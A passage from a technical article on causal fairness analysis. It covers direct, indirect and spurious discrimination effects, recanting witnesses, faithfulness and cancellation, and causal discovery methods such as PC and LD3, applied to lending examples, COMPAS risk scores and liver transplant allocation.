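A bigger problem is that the simulated records alone can't support the conclusion. In the simulation, every highly educated person is a non-believer and everyone else is a believer. Calculating the spurious effect requires the hiring rate of non-believers with little education, but there are none. A company that refused all believers would produce identical records, and its gap would be entirely direct. The result of −1 therefore depends on knowing the company's rule. Avoiding this requires each value of X to occur at every level of the confounders, a condition that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) calls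 positivity.

### The logistic simulation

The paper's other main simulation uses a curved decision rule. Each person has a score, and the logistic function L turns it into a probability that levels off at high scores. Moving from the x0 group to the x1 group adds 1 to the score through the confounder, 0.25 through the mediator and 0.5 directly. In this case the x1 group does better, so the gap is positive. With the decision threshold at zero:

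| Included in the score | Score | Probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (x0 group) | 0 | 0.5000 | |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.2311 |
| Confounder and mediator | 1.25 | 0.7773 | 0.0462 |
| All three (x1 group) | 1.75 | 0.8520 | 0.0747 |

The total is 0.3520, of which 0.2311 is spurious, 0.0462 indirect and 0.0747 direct. The sum printed in the paper appears to swap the spurious and indirect values, but the policy results confirm those in the table. The remaining gap is 0.2773 without the direct effect, 0.3057 without the indirect effect and 0.1209 without the spurious effect. Subtracting each from 0.3520 gives 0.0747, 0.0463 and 0.2311. The paper is therefore right that the spurious effect is the largest.

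The sizes of the three effects are less reliable than their ranking. The curve is steepest near zero, so whichever influence comes first is assigned a larger share. The other version of the explanation formula, which starts from the x0 group, gives 0.1225 direct, 0.0567 indirect and 0.1728 spurious. The direct share rises from 21 to 35 per cent for the same decisions.

For the same reason, subtracting an effect doesn't reliably predict what a reform would do. If everyone had the x0 group's value of the confounder, the model would produce a gap of 0.1792, compared with the 0.1209 that the paper gets by subtraction. Removing the spurious influence is still the best of the three policies, but it narrows the gap less than the formula predicts.

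### Path-specific effects

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that Ctf-IE can't separate fair paths from unfair ones. Zhang, Wu and Wu need that separation to distinguish redlining from the explainable effect of income.

Their path-specific effect starts from the disadvantaged group and switches race to the advantaged value along a chosen set of paths, π:

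Effect along π = P(y | do(x0 along π, x1 elsewhere)) − P(y | do(x1))

A positive value means the disadvantaged group is worse off, so the signs are opposite to those in the loan example. If we ignore age, the effect for that bank is 0.04 along the direct edge and 0.06 along the path through the district.

The calculation is simple for the diagram with postal code and income. The approval rate under do(x1) is a sum, over all postal codes and incomes, of three factors multiplied together:

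P(loan | race, postal code, income) × P(postal code | race) × P(income | race)

Race appears once in each factor. To measure the direct effect, the investigator sets race to x0 in the loan factor and leaves it at x1 in the other two. Setting it to x0 in the postal code factor alone gives the effect of redlining, and setting it to x0 in the income factor alone gives the explainable effect.

If π contains every directed path, the effect equals the whole observed gap, because Zhang, Wu and Wu assume that nothing in the diagram causes race. This equality would fail in the loan example with age, where the directed paths together account for only 10 of the 14 points. Zhang, Wu and Wu's framework has no term for the other 4.

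### The recanting witness

Some path-specific effects can't be calculated. Suppose people's income determines which districts they can afford. The diagram then gains the path Race → Income → Postal code → Loan, which counts as indirect discrimination, while Race → Income → Loan is still explainable.

Measuring the effect along only the discriminatory paths requires income to take two values at once for the same person. The investigator needs to know where a Black applicant would live on the income she would have had if white, but the bank has to judge her on the income she actually has.

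Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like income a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness for π if a path in π reaches it from X, and it has one route to Y that continues a path in π and another that does not. They prove that when such a variable exists, even unlimited experiments can't in general determine the effect along π, although linear models are an exception.

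Their proof uses two models that no data can tell apart. Adapted to loans, each model divides the population into three equal groups, with these incomes:

| Group | Model 1, as white / as Black | Model 2, as white / as Black |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Low / high | High / high |
| One third | High / low | High / low |
| One third | High / low | Low / low |

In both models, two thirds of people would have a high income if they were white, and one third would if they were Black. All high earners and no low earners live in good districts. The bank approves anyone who has a high income or lives in a good district, and approves everyone else with probability one half. It therefore approves two thirds of Black applicants in both models.

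Suppose the Black applicants had the districts they would have had as white people but kept their own incomes. In model 1, everyone would then have either a high income or a good district, so the bank would approve them all. In model 2, a third of them would have neither, and the approval rate would be only five sixths. The effect through postal code is therefore one third in model 1 and one sixth in model 2. To tell which model is right, an investigator would have to know both incomes of the same person, but only one can ever be observed.

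*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a diagram of this shape and finds that two of its four path effects generally cannot be identified without stronger assumptions. In the loan example, these are the effects along the two paths through income. The effects along the direct edge and the path Race → Postal code → Loan don't require those assumptions, so they can still be calculated.

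Zhang, Wu and Wu design their algorithm to return "unknown" for indirect discrimination when it finds a recanting witness. As printed, however, its sorting step can't find a witness if there is only one redlining attribute. The step should put income in two lists, one for variables that start a discriminatory path and one for variables that start any other path, and the overlap would make the algorithm return "unknown". Instead, it puts a variable in the second list only if that variable has no route through the redlining attribute, so the lists never overlap. The algorithm would then switch income to its "white" value everywhere and count the explainable path as discrimination. An investigator should check the diagram for recanting witnesses by hand.

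Ctf-IE avoids the problem because it includes every path through the mediators, so income never has to take two values. For the same reason, it can't leave out a path that is considered justified.

The direct effect has no recanting witness because no variable lies between race and the loan on the direct edge. Zhang, Wu and Wu conclude that the direct effect can always be computed from observational data. This is true in their setting, where the diagram is correct and has no hidden common causes. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the direct effect may also be impossible to identify if a mediator and the decision share even one hidden cause, such as the family wealth missing from the bank's file.

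Even when a direct effect can be computed, its estimated size depends heavily on the diagram. In the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, Zhang, Wu and Wu estimate the effect of sex on having a high income at 0.025 along the direct edge and 0.175 through marital status. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds a total gap of about 19 points in the same dataset and attributes about 16 of them to the direct effect. The overall disparities are similar, so the direct effects probably differ because of the choice of diagram and mediators. An employer accused of direct discrimination on such figures would have good reason to question that choice.

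## When a zero effect shows that an arrow is absent

An employer accused of direct discrimination can dispute the size of the estimated effect, or offer an estimate of zero as proof that the direct edge does not exist. That proof works only if a zero effect implies that the edge is absent. Zhang and Bareinboim prove the converse (Properties 1 to 3), that each of their three effects is zero when the diagram has no path of the matching kind.

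In the loan example, if the bank's rule does not contain race, then telling the bank that an applicant is Black, while keeping district and age the same, does not change any applicant's decision. The direct effect, Ctf-DE, is the average of these changes, so it is zero.

A non-zero Ctf-DE therefore proves that the direct edge exists. This requires no assumption about how influences combine, because no combination of other influences can create a direct effect without that edge.

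Inferring an arrow from a non-zero effect requires a correct model. In the earlier loan example, leaving age out of the file added −0.04 to the estimated direct effect, so the estimate would be −0.04 even for a bank that ignored race completely. The effect itself must also be non-zero, not just the estimate. In the religious hiring simulation, the estimated natural direct effect was 0.015, although the company never considered religion.

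None of the properties lets us infer from a zero effect that an edge is missing. Zhang and Bareinboim's summary table marks Ctf-DE as able to detect direct discrimination, which is correct in the sense that only direct discrimination can make it non-zero. That is enough for a plaintiff, but a defendant who wants to use a zero effect to prove innocence needs a further assumption, usually faithfulness.

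### The Markov condition and faithfulness

Both ideas rest on a rule for reading independences from a diagram, called d-separation. A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet, like the complaint in Race → Complaint ← Loan. Holding a set of variables S fixed blocks a path if either of the following is true:

- The path contains a variable in S that is not a collider.
- The path contains a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S.

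S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Two conditions then connect the diagram to the data:

- Markov condition: if S d-separates two variables in the diagram, they are independent in the data once S is held fixed.
- Faithfulness: if two variables are independent in the data once S is held fixed, S d-separates them in the diagram.

If race affects the loan decision only through district, the Markov condition implies that Black and white applicants from the same district have equal approval rates. Under faithfulness, the converse also holds, so equal rates within each district imply that the diagram has no direct edge from race to the loan decision.

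Chen and Bhatia (2025) note in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* that any distribution a causal diagram generates satisfies the Markov condition. Faithfulness is an additional assumption about the numbers in the model, and some values violate it. Below, an arrow is present if the rule for the variable at its head actually uses the variable at its tail.

### Opposite paths

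Suppose a bank lowers the probability of approval by 0.2 in certain districts, where 20 per cent of white and 50 per cent of Black applicants live. To make up for this, it raises the probability for every Black applicant by 0.06. Ignoring age, and with x = 1 for Black applicants and w = 1 for the marked-down districts, the rule is:

P(approval) = 0.5 − 0.2w + 0.06x

White applicants have an approval rate of 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46, and Black applicants have 0.5 − 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.46. Race and approval are independent in the records, even though two open paths connect them. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes this kind of cancellation along several paths as a way faithfulness can fail.

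An investigator who looked only at the total variation would find no effect, but the separate measures show both paths, with a Ctf-DE of 0.06 and a Ctf-IE of −0.06.

Zhang and Bareinboim simulate a much larger case, with 5,000 samples and hidden confounding. The total variation is 0.0088, the direct effect is −0.8106 and the indirect effect is −0.7965. The two effects nearly cancel even though both are negative, because the version of the explanation formula that starts from the x0 group subtracts the indirect effect. Switching X along the direct edge alone lowers the probability of the outcome by about 0.81, and letting the mediators respond raises it by about 0.80. They conclude that the common practice of relying on total variation is misleading at best.

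Effects along different paths can still cancel within one measure when direct and indirect effects are measured separately. Suppose the bank also rewards applicants who complete a course in household budgeting, and more Black than white applicants take it. If the path through the course contributes +0.06 and the path through district contributes −0.06, Ctf-IE is zero, although both indirect paths carry an effect. The path-specific effects of Zhang, Wu and Wu would separate the two paths here, since neither mediator influences the other.

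### Opposite effects on different people

Cancellation can also happen along a single arrow. Suppose a bank assigns each application at random to one of two loan officers. One approves only white applicants and the other approves only Black applicants. Half of each group gets a loan, so the total variation is zero, and so is Ctf-DE for both groups. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if the officer had believed they were of the other race.

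In symbols, Y = X xor U, where U is a fair coin that stands for the officer and xor gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Zhang and Bareinboim use this rule in several proofs, but with a coin that comes up 0 nine times out of ten, so the effect of X on Y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. As the coin becomes fairer, the effect shrinks to zero, but each person's outcome still depends just as much on X.

If the bank's file names the officer, the problem is easy to find, because approval rates differ by 100 percentage points within each officer's cases. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) covers patterns like this, where every pair of variables looks independent but the three together are dependent. It replaces faithfulness with a weaker assumption under which an algorithm can detect them.

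If the file does not name the officer, no number of records will reveal the discrimination. Even an experiment that randomised the race on application forms would produce an approval rate of one half for both races. The only way to detect this bank's discrimination is to send the same officer the same application twice, with only the race changed. This is hard to do with people, but if a computer program makes the decisions using random choices, an auditor can rerun it from the same random seed.

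### A chain that transmits nothing

Suppose a bank grades districts from 1 to 3, and race affects whether people live in grade 1 or grade 2:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Black applicants | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The bank refuses everyone from grade 3 and treats the other two grades alike. Both arrows in Race → District → Loan are present, since race changes people's districts and district can change the decision. But race never moves anyone into or out of grade 3, so Ctf-IE is zero. Race and approval are also independent, which violates faithfulness.

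If the people in grade 3 would live there whatever their race, this bank discriminates against nobody, because no applicant's decision would change if their race had been different. Landlords may have wronged the families they steered into grade 2 districts, but the bank does not add to that wrong. Plečko and Bareinboim's structural indirect criterion still equals 1, because race is an ancestor of a parent of the decision. The zero effect is therefore a better guide than the criterion to how the bank treats people, but a worse guide to the diagram. The arrows still matter if the bank changes its policy. If it also began refusing applicants from grade 2 districts, a gap of 30 points would appear without any new arrow.

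We can tell from the records that 10 per cent of each group live in grade 3, but not whether the same people would live there whatever their race. Race might move some people into grade 3 and an equal number out of it. In that case, some Black applicants would lose loans because of their race and others would gain them, as with the two loan officers.

### A zero effect in faithful data

In all these examples, faithfulness fails, which might suggest that assuming it would be enough. It would not. Take a bank with no mediators and equal numbers of white and Black applicants, whose decisions depend on race and age as follows:

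| | Up to 40 (z = 0) | Over 40 (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, white applicants | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Share of white applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of Black applicants | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The direct effect of changing race from white to Black averages the two differences, weighted by the ages of the group in question:

- Among white applicants: 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0
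- Among Black applicants: 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.12

The data are nevertheless faithful. The diagram connects every pair of variables among race, age and approval, so it implies no independences, and the data contain none. The approval rate is 0.50 for White applicants and 0.44 for Black applicants, and about 0.48 for older applicants and 0.46 for younger ones. Holding any one of the three variables fixed doesn't make the other two independent either.

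The zero direct effect can change the verdict on the bank. When the calculation starts from white applicants, the explanation formula attributes the whole gap of −0.06 to the spurious path and none to direct discrimination. When it starts from Black applicants, the formula gives a direct contribution of −0.12 and a spurious one of +0.06. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but a defendant would prefer the first and a plaintiff the second.

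Faithfulness doesn't help because it concerns independences, while "Ctf-DE is zero among white applicants" is a statement about one weighted average. To infer from that zero that the arrow is absent, an investigator has to assume that the average would not be zero if the arrow existed.

The weights and the required assumption depend on the measure. For Ctf-IE, the assumption is that the opposite influences of several mediators do not cancel. For the total variation, it is that the direct, indirect and spurious contributions do not cancel.

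One way to justify the condition for Ctf-DE is to argue that the bank's use of race always works in the same direction. If being Black never helps an applicant of any age or district, every difference in the average is zero or negative, so the average can be zero only if every difference with nonzero weight is zero. This assumption is plausible for a loan officer with a simple prejudice, but less plausible for a program trained on thousands of variables, which may learn that the same trait predicts default in one group and repayment in another.

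Another option is to avoid averaging. Chen and Bhatia study predictive models whose inputs are all recorded and share no hidden cause with the prediction. They prove, without assuming faithfulness, that if every combination of input values has some chance of occurring, an input is a direct cause exactly when the prediction still depends on it with all the other inputs held fixed. For the bank in the table, comparing white and Black applicants of the same age makes the differences of 20 points obvious.

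Their definition of a direct cause is also narrower, because changing the input must change the output's probabilities. A bank that assigned cases to the two loan officers by an unrecorded coin toss would pass the test. This loophole would not exist for a deterministic program, because only its inputs affect the result. The test is difficult in practice because of the amount of data it needs, as 100 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

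### A claim that the inference runs both ways

Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025) write in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* that the controlled, natural and counterfactual direct effects are all non-zero exactly when X is a parent of Y. For the controlled direct effect, they cite Zhang and Bareinboim, who prove only that the effect is zero when there is no edge from X to Y.

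The other half of the claim, that a zero effect shows the arrow is absent, is false as stated. The start-up described earlier uses gender in opposite ways for younger and older applicants, and its natural direct effect is zero. Its controlled direct effect is also zero in the form that Maasch and colleagues use, which fixes the mediators and averages over confounders such as age. The bank in the table is a counterexample for Ctf-DE among white applicants. Maasch and colleagues assume faithfulness when they learn a diagram from data, but the claim is false even under that assumption, because the bank's data are faithful.

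Zhang and Bareinboim are more careful elsewhere in the paper. They introduce a weighted controlled direct effect, which averages over the values of the mediators, and warn that a zero does not rule out direct discrimination because effects at different mediator values may cancel. Their method for finding the edge doesn't depend on the faulty half of the claim, since it tests whether X and Y are independent once the other parents of Y are held fixed. But readers who take the claim on its own may treat an estimated direct effect of zero as proof that there is no direct discrimination.

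### Admissibility and finer measures

The absence of a mechanism does imply that the corresponding effect is zero, a property that Plečko and Bareinboim call admissibility. A measure is admissible with respect to a structural criterion if, in every model under consideration, the measure is zero whenever the criterion is 0. Ctf-DE is admissible for the direct criterion, Ctf-IE for the indirect one and Ctf-SE for the spurious one. The total variation is not admissible for any of them, because each of the three mechanisms can make it non-zero when the other two are absent. The total effect is not admissible for the direct or the indirect criterion, because it combines direct and indirect effects.

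Admissibility lets an investigator test the hypothesis that the direct effect is zero. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of direct discrimination, but if the investigator can't reject it, that does not show that the bank ignores race.

On its own, admissibility is a low bar. A "measure" that always equals zero would be admissible for every criterion and would never find anything. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore also compare measures by power. One admissible measure is more powerful than another if, in every model, a zero on the first implies a zero on the second. Measures gain power when they average over smaller groups of people. For the bank in the table, the direct effect of changing race from white to Black depends on the group as follows:

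| Group | Direct effect |
|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.06 |
| White applicants | 0 |
| Black applicants | −0.12 |
| Applicants up to 40 | +0.20 |
| Applicants over 40 | −0.20 |

The effect among all applicants is an average of the effects for white and Black applicants, which are averages of the effects for the two age groups. If both age groups had an effect of zero, all the other rows would be zero too, but the reverse is not true. Power also depends on checking every group at a given level. An investigator who calculated Ctf-DE only for white applicants would miss an effect that appears in the cruder average over all applicants.

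Picking one subgroup can also help a defendant. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up favours men by 10 points among applicants with less than 20 years of education, and treats men and women equally among the rest. The overall direct effect is about 9 points. The company replies that it is mainly interested in highly educated people, among whom the effect is zero. This clears the company only for that subgroup, and the edge from gender to hiring still exists.

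The most detailed possible measure is the effect on a single person. It would expose the two loan officers, but Plečko and Bareinboim show that data can't identify it except in trivial cases, such as when the diagram already rules out the path. Under the standard fairness model, we can calculate the effects for the whole population, for each racial group and for each value of the confounders.

Even individual effects do not always reveal an arrow. In the example with graded districts, the indirect effect is zero for every applicant. The direct arrow can also go undetected if a bank penalises Black applicants only in districts where none of them would live if they were white. The effect from x0 to x1 is calculated with people in the districts where they would live if they were white, so it is zero for everyone. Calculating the effect from x1 to x0 instead reveals the penalty.

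### Is exact cancellation too unlikely to matter?

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the bank that compensates for its districts, the indirect effect is −0.06, and only a bonus of exactly 0.06 cancels it. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* cites a 1995 proof that unfaithful settings have measure zero in linear-Gaussian and discrete models. This means that if the strengths of the arrows were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact cancellation would be zero.

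The weakness of this defence is that banks don't choose their lending rules at random. The bank in the example chose 0.06 to offset the effect of its districts. Thresholds also create exact equalities. A bank that refuses only grade 3 districts treats grades 1 and 2 identically by design, so the chain from race transmits no effect.

Kilbertus and colleagues argue that violations of faithfulness are "by no means pathological" and arise naturally when people design predictors. Their procedure for removing proxy discrimination depends on cancellation. Suppose a program scores applicants from postal code and income, and postal code also affects income:

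- income = β × postal code + other factors
- score = a × postal code + b × income

The total influence of postal code on the score is a + bβ. If β = 0.5 and b = 2, the path through income contributes 1, so the designer solves a + bβ = 0 and sets a = −1. Postal code then has no overall effect on the score, although the program uses it directly and its effect through income remains. The designer has deliberately produced a coincidence that is impossible according to the standard defence.

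Other fairness methods can do the same thing less visibly. A developer may train a program to approve both groups at equal rates, which pushes the total variation towards zero whatever paths are present. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this is almost never enough to control the separate causal effects. A zero total variation from such a program mainly shows that the training worked. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a program to have a Ctf-DE of zero among white applicants. The program could satisfy that constraint by ignoring race, or by favouring Black applicants of one age and disfavouring those of another, as in the table.

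The improbability argument is therefore more convincing for processes that nobody has tuned, such as the combined habits of many independent landlords. It is weakest for systems that someone has adjusted to look fair, which auditors are especially likely to examine.

### Near-cancellation in finite samples

Paths that nearly cancel can also mislead an investigator. Suppose the bank's bonus for Black applicants is 0.07 instead of 0.06, which leaves a gap of one percentage point. With 2,000 applicants in each group, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for the gap is about three points. Reducing the margin to one point would take around 19,000 applicants in each group. With fewer, the bank's records would usually look like those of a bank whose paths cancel exactly, or of one that has no paths.

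The same thing happens inside a single measure. If 51 per cent of the start-up's applicants were older, instead of exactly half, the natural direct effect would rise from zero to 0.4 of a percentage point. Few companies have enough applicants to detect an effect that small, even though gender changes the hiring rate by 20 points at every age.

Statisticians use a stricter assumption to deal with this. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes, who belong to neither of the two research groups, require dependences to exceed a minimum size, λ. For variables that follow a joint normal distribution, λ-strong faithfulness means that if two variables are still connected in the diagram when certain others are held fixed, their correlation given those others is greater than λ in absolute value. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness.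 A larger λ rules out more near-cancellations, so Zhang and Spirtes treat it as a rough index of how stable the causal system is.

The stricter assumption allows an error guarantee that ordinary faithfulness cannot give. Under ordinary faithfulness, a method for learning diagrams may get every faithful system right with enough data, but no single sample size is enough for all of them, because there is always a system closer to cancellation. Zhang and Spirtes suggest that something like strong faithfulness is close to necessary for such a guarantee, unless the investigator has substantial background knowledge.

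The measure-zero defence does not work for strong faithfulness, however. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) show why in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, using three variables, which could be race, district and a credit score. In a linear model, let a be the strength of Race → District, b that of District → Score, and c that of Race → Score. The covariance between race and score is then c + ab. The settings where this equals zero form a curved surface inside the cube of all possible values of a, b and c. The surface has no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes the settings close to it, and these do take up volume. If all three strengths are drawn at random between −1 and 1, c + ab falls within 0.05 of zero about 5 per cent of the time.

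This is one of six relations that must stay away from zero in a three-variable diagram, and the number grows quickly with more variables. Uhler and colleagues find that the excluded region can be large even when λ is as small as 0.01 and the diagram is sparse, with ten variables each connected to two others on average. Since the relevant λ shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 records. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that later work on nonlinear models confirmed these results.

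Uhler and colleagues' calculation assumes that every combination of strengths is equally likely, which real lending systems may not resemble. It also concerns investigators who don't know the order in which the variables influence one another. Uhler and colleagues point out that the problem disappears in the three-variable case if the order is known, because the investigator can test each arrow directly. The test for the direct edge is whether race and score are associated among people from the same district. That association depends only on c, so the path through district can't mask it.

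An investigator of lending usually knows most of this order, because an applicant's race comes before their address, and their address comes before the bank's decision. Knowing the order solves the problem of the bank that compensates for its districts. But an investigator who looks only at averages still can't detect the two loan officers, or the bank that treats older and younger applicants in opposite ways, because in those cases the opposite influences act along the same arrow.

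## Finding out from data whether the arrow exists

The tests so far require knowing the diagram, or at least the order in which the variables influence one another, and often nobody knows either. An outsider may have only the bank's records, and experts may disagree about whether address affects income or the reverse. Causal discovery is the attempt to learn the diagram, or the part of it that matters, from the records. Zhang, Wu and Wu use an algorithm called PC, named after two of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

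### How PC removes an edge

PC is a constraint-based method, which means that it works from the independences it finds in the data. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, set out its steps. Take a bank whose decision depends on district and age but not on race. Race affects district, and age is unrelated to both. PC would proceed as follows:

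1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line, which gives six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence and remove the line if the test finds no association. The lines from age to race and from age to district disappear.
3. Test each remaining pair again with one neighbouring variable held fixed. Black and white applicants from the same district have equal approval rates, so the line between race and loan disappears.
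4. Repeat with two variables held fixed, then three, until there are no combinations left to test.
5. Look for two unconnected variables with a shared neighbour. If PC removed the line between them without holding that neighbour fixed, both arrows must point into it. This gives District → Loan ← Age.
6. Add any other arrowheads that these imply.

The line between race and district stays without an arrowhead, even with more data of this kind, because Race → District and District → Race fit the same independences. Common sense is enough to choose Race → District, since a person's address doesn't determine their race.

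Steps 2 to 4 rely on faithfulness, because PC treats every independence as proof that an arrow is missing. The earlier bank, for example, gives Black applicants a bonus of exactly 0.06 to offset the effect of its districts. Race and approval are therefore independent in the file as a whole, so PC removes the line between them in step 2 and never compares applicants from the same district. Step 5 then produces Race → District ← Loan, which wrongly implies that the bank's decision affects where people live.

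PC also assumes that no two variables share a hidden common cause. Suppose a bank ignores race but marks down applicants from certain districts, and that family wealth, which isn't in the data, affects both where people live and whether they get a loan. For simplicity, suppose also that wealth doesn't depend on race. Black families at every level of wealth live in the marked-down districts, but the white families there are mostly poor, so white applicants from those districts get fewer loans than their Black neighbours. PC detects this difference and keeps the line between race and loan, which makes the bank appear to favour Black applicants even though it never considers race.

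A third difficulty is that no test can prove independence. PC removes a line whenever the test fails to find an association at the chosen significance level, so real arrows can disappear when the dataset is small. A stricter level, such as 0.005 instead of 0.05, removes more real arrows. According to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, one wrong test can affect the whole structure, and even the order of the variables in the dataset can change the result. Glymour and colleagues add that these searches generally provide neither error probabilities for finite samples nor confidence intervals for the diagram.

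Two other algorithms appear in most comparisons:

- FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows for hidden common causes. It marks the end of an edge with a circle if the data don't show whether an arrowhead belongs there. The price is that it often leaves edges unresolved.
- GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) starts with no edges. It adds whichever edge most improves a score that measures how well the diagram fits, usually with a penalty for complexity, and then removes edges for as long as this improves the score. Like PC, it assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

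With unlimited data, GES and PC would reach the same answer under nearly the same assumptions, but with real samples their answers may differ. *Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* points out that all three algorithms assume faithfulness.

### LD3: looking only for the causes of the decision

To find out whether a bank uses race, an investigator doesn't need the whole diagram. LD3, short for "local discovery for direct discrimination", is the method that Maasch and colleagues propose for this narrower question. It finds the parents of Y and then checks whether X is one of them. For the loan example, the steps are:

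1. Discard variables that are unrelated to both race and the decision.
2. Discard variables whose association with the decision disappears once race is held fixed.
3. Set aside variables that are unrelated to race overall but become associated with it once the decision is held fixed. These are other influences on the decision, like age in the PC example.
4. Test whether each remaining variable is still associated with the decision when race and all the other variables from steps 3 and 4 are held fixed. Those that are must be parents of the decision, either mediators or confounders.
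5. Hold these parents fixed and test whether race and the decision are independent. If they are, LD3 reports no edge from race to the decision. Otherwise it reports an edge.

LD3 also picks out the parents among the variables from step 3 and uses the full set of parents to estimate the weighted controlled direct effect. The number of tests LD3 runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas for PC it can grow exponentially.

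Because of step 5, LD3 does better than PC on the bank that offsets its districts. LD3 identifies district as a parent, compares applicants from the same district and finds the bonus. It would still miss the discrimination by the two loan officers with opposite prejudices, even if the file recorded which officer handled each application. Step 5 holds fixed only parents that are related to race, and the officer is unrelated to race because the bank assigns officers at random.

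LD3 relies on these assumptions:

- The Markov condition and faithfulness hold, and the diagram has no cycles.
- The file contains no effects of the decision, such as whether the applicant later bought a house, and the decision can't affect the protected attribute.
- The file contains every parent of the decision.

The last assumption is the most demanding, although it is weaker than PC's ban on hidden common causes. Leaving out family wealth does no harm if it affects only where people live and what they earn, and the bank sees only address and income. But if loan officers also guess at wealth from an applicant's clothes, a parent of the loan decision is missing.

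Maasch and colleagues simulate such omissions in a model with a true direct effect of 1.25. Hiding variables that don't directly affect the outcome leaves the estimate at about 1.25, but hiding one confounder that directly affects the outcome raises the estimate to 1.70. The direct edge existed in every run, so the simulation doesn't measure how often a hidden parent makes LD3 report an edge that isn't there.

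LD3 can also overlook parents that are in the file. On simulated data about Tuscan grape growing, it found 95 per cent of the outcome's parents with 1,000 records but only 55 per cent with 250. An overlooked parent can leave a path open in step 5, just as a hidden one can, so the procedure may wrongly find direct discrimination when the file is small.

### Race and the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Maasch and colleagues analyse records of 6,150 defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. The seven candidate variables cover age, sex, the current charge, and adult and juvenile criminal history. They run LD3 at three significance levels.

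LD3 finds an edge from race to the risk score at every level. The estimated direct effect is about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, compared with a raw gap of 1.6 points between Black and white defendants. PC and LDECC, another local method, also find the edge. Of the three, only LD3 identifies juvenile offences as a parent of the score, which matches the developer's documentation.

Taken literally, the edge means that race is one of the program's inputs. But the developer says the program considers factors besides criminal history, and the file may not contain them all. If a missing input differs between Black and white defendants, LD3 would attribute its influence to race. The result is a good reason to ask the developer for the full list of inputs, but it doesn't establish that race is one of them.

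The second outcome is whether the defendant actually reoffended within two years. This isn't a decision, so an arrow from race would not show that a court or a program had discriminated. LD3's estimated direct effect is close to zero and not statistically significant at any level. Whether there is an edge is less clear:

| Significance level | LD3: edge from race | LD3: direct effect | PC: edge from race | PC: direct effect |
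|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | No | 0.003 | Yes | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | Yes | 0.007 | Yes | 0.059 |
| 0.05 | Yes | 0.005 | Yes | 0.004 |

An edge with an average effect of zero could mean that race has opposite effects on different people, or that the test for the edge gave a false positive. PC's estimates have a simpler explanation. At the two stricter levels, PC finds only race and prior offences as parents of reoffending, and at 0.05 it adds age and sex. The Black defendants in the file are on average five years younger than the white ones, so much of the apparent effect of race at the stricter levels is probably an effect of age.

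### Sex and liver transplants

The other case study concerns adults on the US waiting list for a liver. The national policy ranks patients by criteria including medical urgency, compatibility and location. Maasch and colleagues analyse 21,101 patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022. Using LD3, they find an edge from sex to receiving a liver in both periods, and the estimated direct effect is statistically significant in every setting.

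LD3's list of parents looks sensible. It includes the initial severity score, age, region and exception status, all of which the policy uses, as well as weight and diagnosis. But weight is only a partial measure of body size, so two patients of the same weight may not be able to take the same donor livers. If the data include no good measure of which livers fit a patient, LD3 could report the influence of fit as an edge from sex.

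PC and LDECC both find that sex has a direct effect, but this is weak evidence. They often leave out known criteria such as the severity score, and sometimes they find no other parents. In those cases, there is nothing to hold fixed, so the "direct effect" is just the raw gap between men and women. PC also draws arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age.

LD3 is much faster than PC or LDECC. In the COMPAS experiments, PC and LDECC took 46 times as long on average and ran at least 11.7 times as many tests. On the transplant data, PC took between 2,295 and 5,870 times as long, and LDECC between 197 and 5,774 times. LD3's speed makes it practical to repeat the analysis with other settings or on random halves of the data, though it doesn't make the answer correct.

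Maasch and colleagues describe all these results as "only preliminary qualitative indicators" and call for further analysis. They also point out that LD3 can't distinguish confounders from mediators, so it can't separate indirect from spurious discrimination.

### When the method changes the answer

In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) compare the causal discovery methods PC, FCI, GES and SBCN, the last of which was designed for studying discrimination. Their version of the COMPAS data has five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences and violent reoffending within two years. PC and FCI draw a direct edge from race to reoffending, but GES and SBCN don't. The total effect of race ranges from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the diagram.

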